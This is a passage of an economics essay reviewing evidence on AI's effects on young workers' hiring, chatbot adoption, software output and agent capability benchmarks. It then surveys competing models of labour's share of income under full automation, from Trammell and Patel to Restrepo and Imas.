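National data raise more doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. The direction is the same in both sources, but the 19 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for all young Americans.

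### Hiring moves before layoffs

Young workers' employment fell in exposed jobs because firms hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young people left their jobs had fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. However, they cite one study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs in California.

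AI that is not good enough to justify dismissing a worker may still justify not replacing one who leaves. The employer has already paid to recruit and train its current staff, and they know how to work together. Dismissing one saves a wage, but the firm may also have to reorganise everyone else's work. When somebody leaves, the employer can reconsider the whole job, much as a factory owner can choose a different design when a machine that needs a fixed crew wears out.

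Job effects are therefore likely to appear first among young people. Suppose a firm recruits only people aged 22, and everyone stays until 62. If it cuts recruitment by a fifth, the number of staff aged 22 to 25 falls by 5 per cent after one year and 20 per cent after four. The same cut reduces total staff by only 0.5 per cent after one year and 2 per cent after four.

The same arithmetic applies whatever caused the cut in hiring. Hiring and departures have both slowed across the American economy since 2022, which hurts people looking for their first job even in occupations that AI barely affects. The evidence for AI's effect therefore comes from comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones.

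The comparison with fixed equipment also does not explain everything. If firms were only waiting for people to leave, they should also be failing to replace experienced staff in exposed occupations, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this. AI may therefore be replacing beginners specifically, because it can do the routine, easily checked tasks that firms used to give them. That would be worse for people starting out, but the loss of junior posts would then not be an early sign that AI will replace experienced workers too.

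### Firms that use chatbots and firms that don't

If AI is behind the fall in hiring, the fall should be larger at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

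Most of the employers were already promoting chatbots. In workplaces that encouraged their use, provided a company version and offered training, 93 per cent of workers had tried one for work and 19 per cent said it saved them more than an hour a day. But chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, even among people who used them daily, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2 per cent.

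The work itself did change. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output or fitting it into existing procedures. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed people, but too few switched to affect the average.

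Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is evidence against the view that AI caused the decline, but comparing adopters with other firms can mislead, as it does with robots. An employer that has not yet adopted AI may still stop hiring beginners because it expects to need fewer of them soon. Business may also move between firms in ways that such comparisons do not capture.

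Studies that identify AI adopters in different ways have found different results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger on falling junior employment. They identify adopters by advertisements for jobs that need AI skills, which is a poor guide to who uses an ordinary chatbot but may pick out firms making larger changes. The results would be compatible if giving workers chatbots has little effect on hiring and rebuilding a business around AI has a larger one.

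The Danish records also end two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves) were very useful. But newer French evidence shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer permanent contracts were ending as well. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

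### Programmers write more but release little more

AI agents have advanced further in software development than in any other occupation. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise.

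Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match either. If the two percentages applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

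When managers have ordered staff to submit more pull requests, a developer can easily comply by splitting one large change into two small ones. But the gap between coding and releases probably also reflects real bottlenecks. Somebody has to decide what to build, check the code, test it with the rest of the system and persuade customers to use it. AI has multiplied the output of coding, but people still do much of the other work at the old speed. Early factory owners had a similar experience when they put electric motors on their old shafts and belts.

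As with other bottlenecks, the people who can do the remaining tasks may become more valuable. But if companies don't need many more releases, they can produce the ones they need with fewer people. Neither study measured employment, and both cover organisations that had little time to redesign how they check and release software.

### How fast the boundary is moving

A study of jobs takes a year or two to produce, and the machines may have changed a great deal by then. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tracks more directly how much human work machines can do. It gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the freelancer's.

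| | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The later figures come from Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). In 13 months the best agents went from failing at almost every project to matching the professional on two in five of them. The Danish employment records end ten months before the first of these results, and the American payroll data end five months before the last. No employment study yet covers the period in which agents could do a large part of this work.

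The index measures what machines can do rather than what firms have adopted, and its use of freelance projects makes machines look more able to replace workers than they would be in many company jobs. A freelance project comes with written instructions, and the client can judge the finished work without knowing who did it. Many jobs inside a company are harder to separate from the work around them. Feigenbaum and Gross make the same distinction between tasks that stand alone and tasks, like connecting calls, that are tied to the rest of the business. AT&T had to change how it did business to adopt dial telephones, whereas a client can replace a freelancer with an AI agent on the next project.

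### Does AI shorten the long run?

Much of the delay in older cases came from equipment that lasted for years. A company that subscribes to AI software doesn't have to wait for anything to wear out, and can switch to a better model in a day, often without buying any equipment.

AI software runs in data centres, which take years to plan, build and connect to a power supply. A single AI system can serve many firms, but only if there is enough computing power for all of them. Automation therefore still needs fixed equipment, but that equipment has moved from the firms that employ the workers to the companies that supply the AI.

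In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) identifies the main point of dispute as how fast organisations can change. Those he calls alarmed expect AI to replace much office work within about ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said it could displace half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. Those he calls patient, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. They argue that the technology has basic limitations and that companies will be slow to reorganise.

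The results on freelance projects are strong evidence against the first of these arguments, because agents overcame many of their limitations within about a year. They have much less bearing on the second. Danish employers adopted chatbots within two years but had still not changed how many people they employed. American programmers multiplied their coding activity, but the amount of software they released grew much less.

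New firms could speed the adoption of AI, much as new factory buildings sped the adoption of electricity, because founders can organise a software or accounting business around AI from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built on AI employ fewer people, with more technical and senior staff. If customers move to such firms, the old ones may lose business before they have finished reorganising. How long AI takes to replace workers would then depend on how readily customers switch. They may switch quickly when buying a translation or a logo, but slowly when choosing a hospital or a bank.

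AI probably greatly shortens the time before machines replace workers in jobs where clients can buy the work one piece at a time, and shortens it much less where the work is part of a larger system. The sixty years AT&T took to automate its telephone exchanges are unlikely to be a guide to either case. Much of that delay came from small towns where expensive switching equipment did not pay, whereas small firms can rent the same AI as large ones.

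### The American pay share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's goods and services. The International Business Times reported in "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy" (December 2026) that the share was on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. The figure excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work, so it is lower than measures of the labour share that include those earnings.

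There is little basis yet for attributing this figure to AI. Labour's share was falling long before generative AI, and it can also drop when profits rise quickly, even if nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. An AI investment boom could cause such a drop by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power, before AI has replaced many workers. Separating these causes would require figures for individual industries and firms over more than a few quarters.

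## The dispute over labour's share under full automation

A labour share of about half is low by American standards, but some economists expect labour's share to fall almost to zero once AI and robots can do all work. Others think it could settle well above zero, or even rise. The two groups disagree partly about technology and partly about what people will want to buy.

Under full automation, machines can perform every task in production for less than people now earn for it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell uses roughly this definition and points out that in almost every economic model, full automation leads to much higher output and a much lower labour share. The wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share, so if the share fell from 60 to 6 per cent while output per worker rose 20-fold, the wage would double. The number of people with jobs also depends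 on how many want to work at the wage on offer, and some might prefer to live on investments or public payments.

### Trammell and Patel's argument

In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which revives an argument by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty held that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys fortunes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but probably right about the future. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

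1. A small group owns most capital, saves more than other people and earns higher returns.
2. Capital and labour have so far been gross complements. As capital grew, its return fell and wages rose, which limited the inequality that comes from owning capital.
3. Machines will eventually be able to make everything that people make, or a close substitute for it.
4. Capital and labour will then be gross substitutes, and capital will keep growing faster than the number of workers.
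5. Capital's share of income will therefore approach 100 per cent, and without heavy redistribution inequality will become extreme.

In one analogy, capital in the past was like oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more but slightly lowers the price of water. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that their combined income drops. Robots that need no workers would be different, because they would stay useful however many there were.

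Piketty assumed that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, was above 1 in the past too. Trammell and Patel reject this, citing the many estimates below 1. They add that among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas if a shortage of labour had not held back capital's growth, each advance in technology should have raised the growth rate permanently.

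Their other evidence is that inventors mostly try to save labour. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same work, a 1 per cent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as the same improvement in the workers. This evidence is weaker, because the firms in Kennedy's model favour saving labour whenever it is a large enough part of their costs, whatever σ is. But if σ had been above 1, such inventions should have driven income shares to an extreme, and the shares stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

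None of this commits Trammell and Patel to a low σ in the future, because full automation would change the production function, as in Growiec's model. A low σ in the past makes their forecast more dramatic, because full automation would then remove something that had limited inequality.

Trammell and Patel base their premise that machines will eventually be able to do everything partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' combined answers gave a 25 per cent chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2058, and a 50 per cent chance by just after 2100. They might give earlier dates now, since much of the recent progress came after the survey.

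### Can capital keep growing?

Albrecht replied in January 2026 that claiming capital's share of income will rise is much weaker than claiming it will reach 100 per cent. People invest only if the return covers both the value their machines lose (depreciation) and compensation for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return on one more machine ever falls below that total, capital stops growing, and labour keeps some of the income.

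In the strike example, suppose σ is 2, α is 0.35, and K and L both start at 1, with each unit of capital costing one unit of output. The return before depreciation starts at 35 per cent a year. As capital grows, the return falls towards 12.25 per cent (α squared when σ is 2) but never reaches it.

| Return that savers require, including depreciation | Capital per worker when growth stops | Labour's share | Wage compared with the start |
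|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.2 | 63% | 1.03 times |
| 20% | 8.6 | 39% | 1.7 times |
| 15% | 68 | 18% | 3.5 times |
| 12% | never stops | approaches zero | grows without limit |

The wage rises in every row, and it rises most where labour's share falls furthest. In this example, any required return below 12.25 per cent leads to a labour share of zero, though Albrecht calls that outcome a "knife-edge". He is right, however, that a σ above 1 is not enough to produce it. Trammell and Patel's conclusion also depends on the return staying high enough for ever.

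Albrecht thinks fast progress could prevent that. A graphics chip loses value mainly because next year's chip is better, and he considers total depreciation of 30 per cent a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. Adding 3 per cent for waiting gives the 33 per cent in the top row.

However, the progress that makes machines obsolete also makes new ones cheaper. If a machine costs $100,000 and must earn 33 per cent of its price each year, it has to earn $33,000. If equally good machines become 25 per cent cheaper every year, one bought five years later costs about $24,000 and has to earn only about $8,000 a year. When σ is above 1, the value of what a machine produces never falls below a certain level, so the required earnings eventually drop below that level. And if progress stops, so does obsolescence. Obsolescence can therefore delay the growth of capital but is unlikely to stop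 it permanently.

Scarce land or energy would be a more lasting limit. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income and that this share shows little sign of rising, although they expect it to rise if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet. Even then, the income that machine owners lost could go to landowners instead of workers. In his forum post, Trammell shows that if robots are perfect substitutes for people and both need scarce resources, adding robots lowers the wage.

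Albrecht describes another route to a labour share of zero, in which capital and labour are perfect substitutes and labour becomes worthless. But perfect substitution alone does not make labour worthless. Trammell writes output in this case as Y = AK + BL, where A and B are the productivity of a machine and of a worker. The wage is then B, however many machines there are. So this route also requires capital to keep growing for labour's share to approach zero.

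### Krier's objection to long chains of assumptions

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, also replied to the essay. According to Albrecht, he too concluded that it describes a knife-edge case. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Krier's broader objection that forecasts of this kind combine many assumptions, any of which could change the result, and that people tend to forget how fragile the combination is. Krier finds such forecasts useful for widening the range of possibilities people consider, but rarely a good enough basis for acting now.

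If a forecast needs five independent assumptions and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a specific date or tax rate in the distant future. The same doubt applies to forecasts that labour will keep a large share of income, which need their own assumptions about technology and taste.

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists several premises they do not state: people still own most capital, governments still protect that property, and people keep control over AI systems far more capable than themselves. He finds this combination implausible. Forecasts of inequality between people depend on these premises, but the forecast for labour's share does not, because income from capital counts as capital's share whoever or whatever owns it.

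### Pay capped by the cost of computing

Trammell and Patel do not settle how high the wage would be, and in notes added in January 2026 they acknowledge that it might be very high. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds an upper limit on the wage. He assumes that computers, controlling robots where necessary, can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

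Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Three units of compute can replace any one worker, and each unit produces $10,000 of output a year. A firm will pay a worker at most $30,000 a year, because it could use three units of compute instead. In a competitive market it won't pay less, since hiring the worker frees compute that can earn $30,000 elsewhere. With 700 units of compute, output is $10 million and labour's share is 30 per cent. With 9,700 units, output is $100 million and labour's share is 3 per cent, but the wage is still $30,000.

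If all 100 workers left the larger economy, output would fall by 3 per cent, which is exactly their share of income. There is no longer the gap Wieser described between what an input earns and what its owner would lose without it. Restrepo's title refers to this change. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that "we would not be missed" in the world he describes.

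Labour's share in his model can't exceed people's share of all computing power, counting human brains as well as machines. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a brain and about 10²¹ for all computers together. On those figures, eight billion human brains still had at least 80,000 times as much computing power as the machines. But computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second, which would make labour's share negligible. The comparison is rough, because software may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

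Many people could still work even if labour's share were tiny. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more valuable, so firms eventually use compute for all of it. Supplementary work does not have to expand for output to grow, and firms may leave some of it to people because compute earns more elsewhere.

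Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines may never take over much of today's work. This is more cautious than the argument Fortune (2026) attributed to him, that most human work won't be automated. In his model, people who keep these jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them with compute, since firms would otherwise replace them. The model therefore allows many jobs to survive without steadily rising pay.

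### Would workers gain?

Restrepo also proves that total wages under full automation are at least as high as before any automation. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything in the old way, they could earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy, workers as a group therefore cannot earn less outside the zone.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that this comparison starts from an economy with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. In the ten-task example with σ at 0.5, the wage ended at its original level, as Restrepo's theorem allows. But workers who started with seven tasks automated would lose more than three-quarters of their pay.

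Another weakness of the zone is that workers today use a lot of equipment, and people who moved there would have to pay for theirs at prices set by an economy full of AI. Trammell's forum post shows how this could lower wages. In one of his examples, capital can work alone, as robots do, or serve as tools for people. If robots improve and tools do not, investors move their money from tools to robots. When capital and labour each have a weight of one half in work done with tools, doubling the productivity of robots leaves workers with a quarter as many tools and halves the wage. If technology that helps workers improves as fast as the robots, wages rise instead.

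Wages can change gradually or suddenly, depending on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that they adjust gradually if firms know how to automate a job but lack the compute to do it. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, wages can drop as soon as it arrives. The drop is certain when software takes over the last task that a group of workers could do, because those workers have no other task to move to.

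### Rising wages with a vanishing share

In Restrepo's model, a fixed amount of compute can always replace a worker, so the wage has a ceiling. *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) shows that wages can grow without limit while labour's share still approaches zero.

The model economy has many industries. Robots can do every task, but firms use them only where they cost less than people. The central condition is self-replication, meaning that once machines are cheap enough, firms can profitably make robots with machines and other robots. Some households are patient and keep saving, so capital grows and wages rise relative to the price of robots. Firms then automate one occupation after another, while workers retrain for those not yet automated.

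Some occupations may always be left for people. Wages can keep rising if people are still very productive in some essential industries when robots have nearly displaced them, and if the cost of changing occupation stays within a limit. But people's spending does not shift towards the remaining human work fast enough to maintain labour's share. Income from ownership can also grow in a way that income from work cannot, because a person can own a thousand machines but can only do one person's work.

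For example, suppose labour starts with 60 per cent of income, total wages grow by 2 per cent a year and capital's income grows by 5 per cent. After a century, total wages are seven times as high, but labour's share is below 8 per cent.

Labour's share can fall towards zero without new inventions or a high σ in any industry. In an earlier draft, Ray and Mookherjee (2020) noted that the whole economy behaves as if σ were above 1 even when labour is hard to replace with capital in every industry. Low estimates of σ for individual industries therefore can't rule out a vanishing labour share.

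The 2021 version gives four ways in which labour could keep a positive share. Making robots might always require people, or some other industry might be impossible to automate. People might be able to improve their skills without limit in the same occupation. Or, as they grow richer, they might spend an increasing part of their income on things that people make.

### Goods valued because people make them

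Some goods lose value if a machine makes them. Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo thinks enough compute could overcome most preferences of this kind. He doubts that parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor just because it lacked a human touch.

Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep labour's share high. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

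u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work that people buy for its own sake. Machines alone can bring satisfaction almost to 10, while human work can never add more than 1. But the amount of human work per person is limited, and machines can multiply. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings. With L fixed at 1, this gives

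| Machine-made goods, K | Price of a unit of human work, in machine-made goods | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 7 | 40 | 85% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity lowers the price by more than half, so spending on these goods falls. When K is 10, labour receives 99 per cent of spending although it provides only about 6 per cent of satisfaction. The wage also rises enormously, and everyone who works provides something like music or sport.

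Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility. They usually treat consumption goods and new machines as a single product, so labour can remain scarce only if it is needed for both. They also tend to assume that people buy the same mix of goods however rich they become.

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run. One reason is that other things will be scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical objects and patented products. Some machine-made goods may also stay valuable in any quantity because people use them to compete. An army that doubles its drones gains nothing if its enemy does the same, but either side would fall behind if it stopped buying them. Rich people may compete for status through their investments instead of by hiring servants or performers.

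Time also limits demand for human services. Listening to a singer for an hour takes time that the listener could spend on something else, and machines may make the alternatives much better. Trammell points out that people wouldn't go back to riding slow, bumpy horses even if the rides were free. Similarly, if the alternatives are good enough, people might not want some human services even for free.

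He puts most weight on new products. The formula assumes that machines only make more of the same goods, but they could also invent goods that no quantity of the old ones could replace. Suppose K doubles from 5 to 10. With no new products, labour's share rises from 52 to 99 per cent. If inventions also raise the maximum satisfaction machines can provide from 10 to 20, so that people tire of machine-made goods half as quickly, labour's share falls from 52 to 35 per cent.

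History gives some support to this. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend almost all their extra income on songs, but people invented cars and telephones to spend it on. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share fell as the country grew richer because new technology outweighed this preference.

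In *What will be scarce?*, Imas is more hopeful about human work. He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of its value. In an experiment with art prints, he and Graelin Mandel found that people valued human-made work 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but AI-generated work only 21 per cent more. Starbucks reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas per shop after deciding that customers valued hospitality.

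Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but he doesn't expect it to approach zero. He notes that relational work such as teaching, care and hospitality already employs nearly 50 million Americans. That number probably overstates how much people want a human to do the work, since most hospitals employ nurses because no machine can do the job. It won't be clear how many patients would insist on a human nurse unless they can choose a machine that is just as good.

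Trammell replied that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-made goods since the Dark Ages, but that people, though now hundreds of times richer, still spend almost nothing on human performers. His comparison is also narrow, because performing is a small part of the work Imas has in mind. But it shows that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to what everyone will buy after centuries of new inventions.

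### Where the forecasts part

Several of these forecasts agree about labour's share and still differ about wages or jobs.

| Forecast | Labour's share | Wage | Jobs | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Patel | approaches zero | could be high | may remain | machines can make close substitutes for everything, and capital keeps growing |
| Albrecht's middle case | falls, then settles | rises | remain | the return on capital eventually falls to what savers require |
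| Restrepo | approaches zero | has a ceiling | many may remain | a finite amount of compute can replace any worker |
| Ray and Mookherjee | approaches zero | can rise without limit | people keep changing occupation | machines and robots can make robots, and demand does not shift towards human work |
| Trammell's formula, without new products | approaches 100% | rises steeply | all in work valued for being human | people tire of machine-made goods |
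| Imas | may fall, but not to zero | no clear forecast | move to relational work | people want more human service as they grow richer |

The premise also affects which taxes would help workers. Trammell and Patel propose a global, progressive tax on capital and accept that it would slow growth. Albrecht objects that savers would respond by investing less, which would leave workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This objection is serious in his middle case, where more capital raises the wage, but much weaker in Restrepo's long run, where the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital.

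Trammell expects most people under full automation to live mainly on investments or redistribution, even if wages are high. About a quarter of Americans now have no wealth or owe more than they own.
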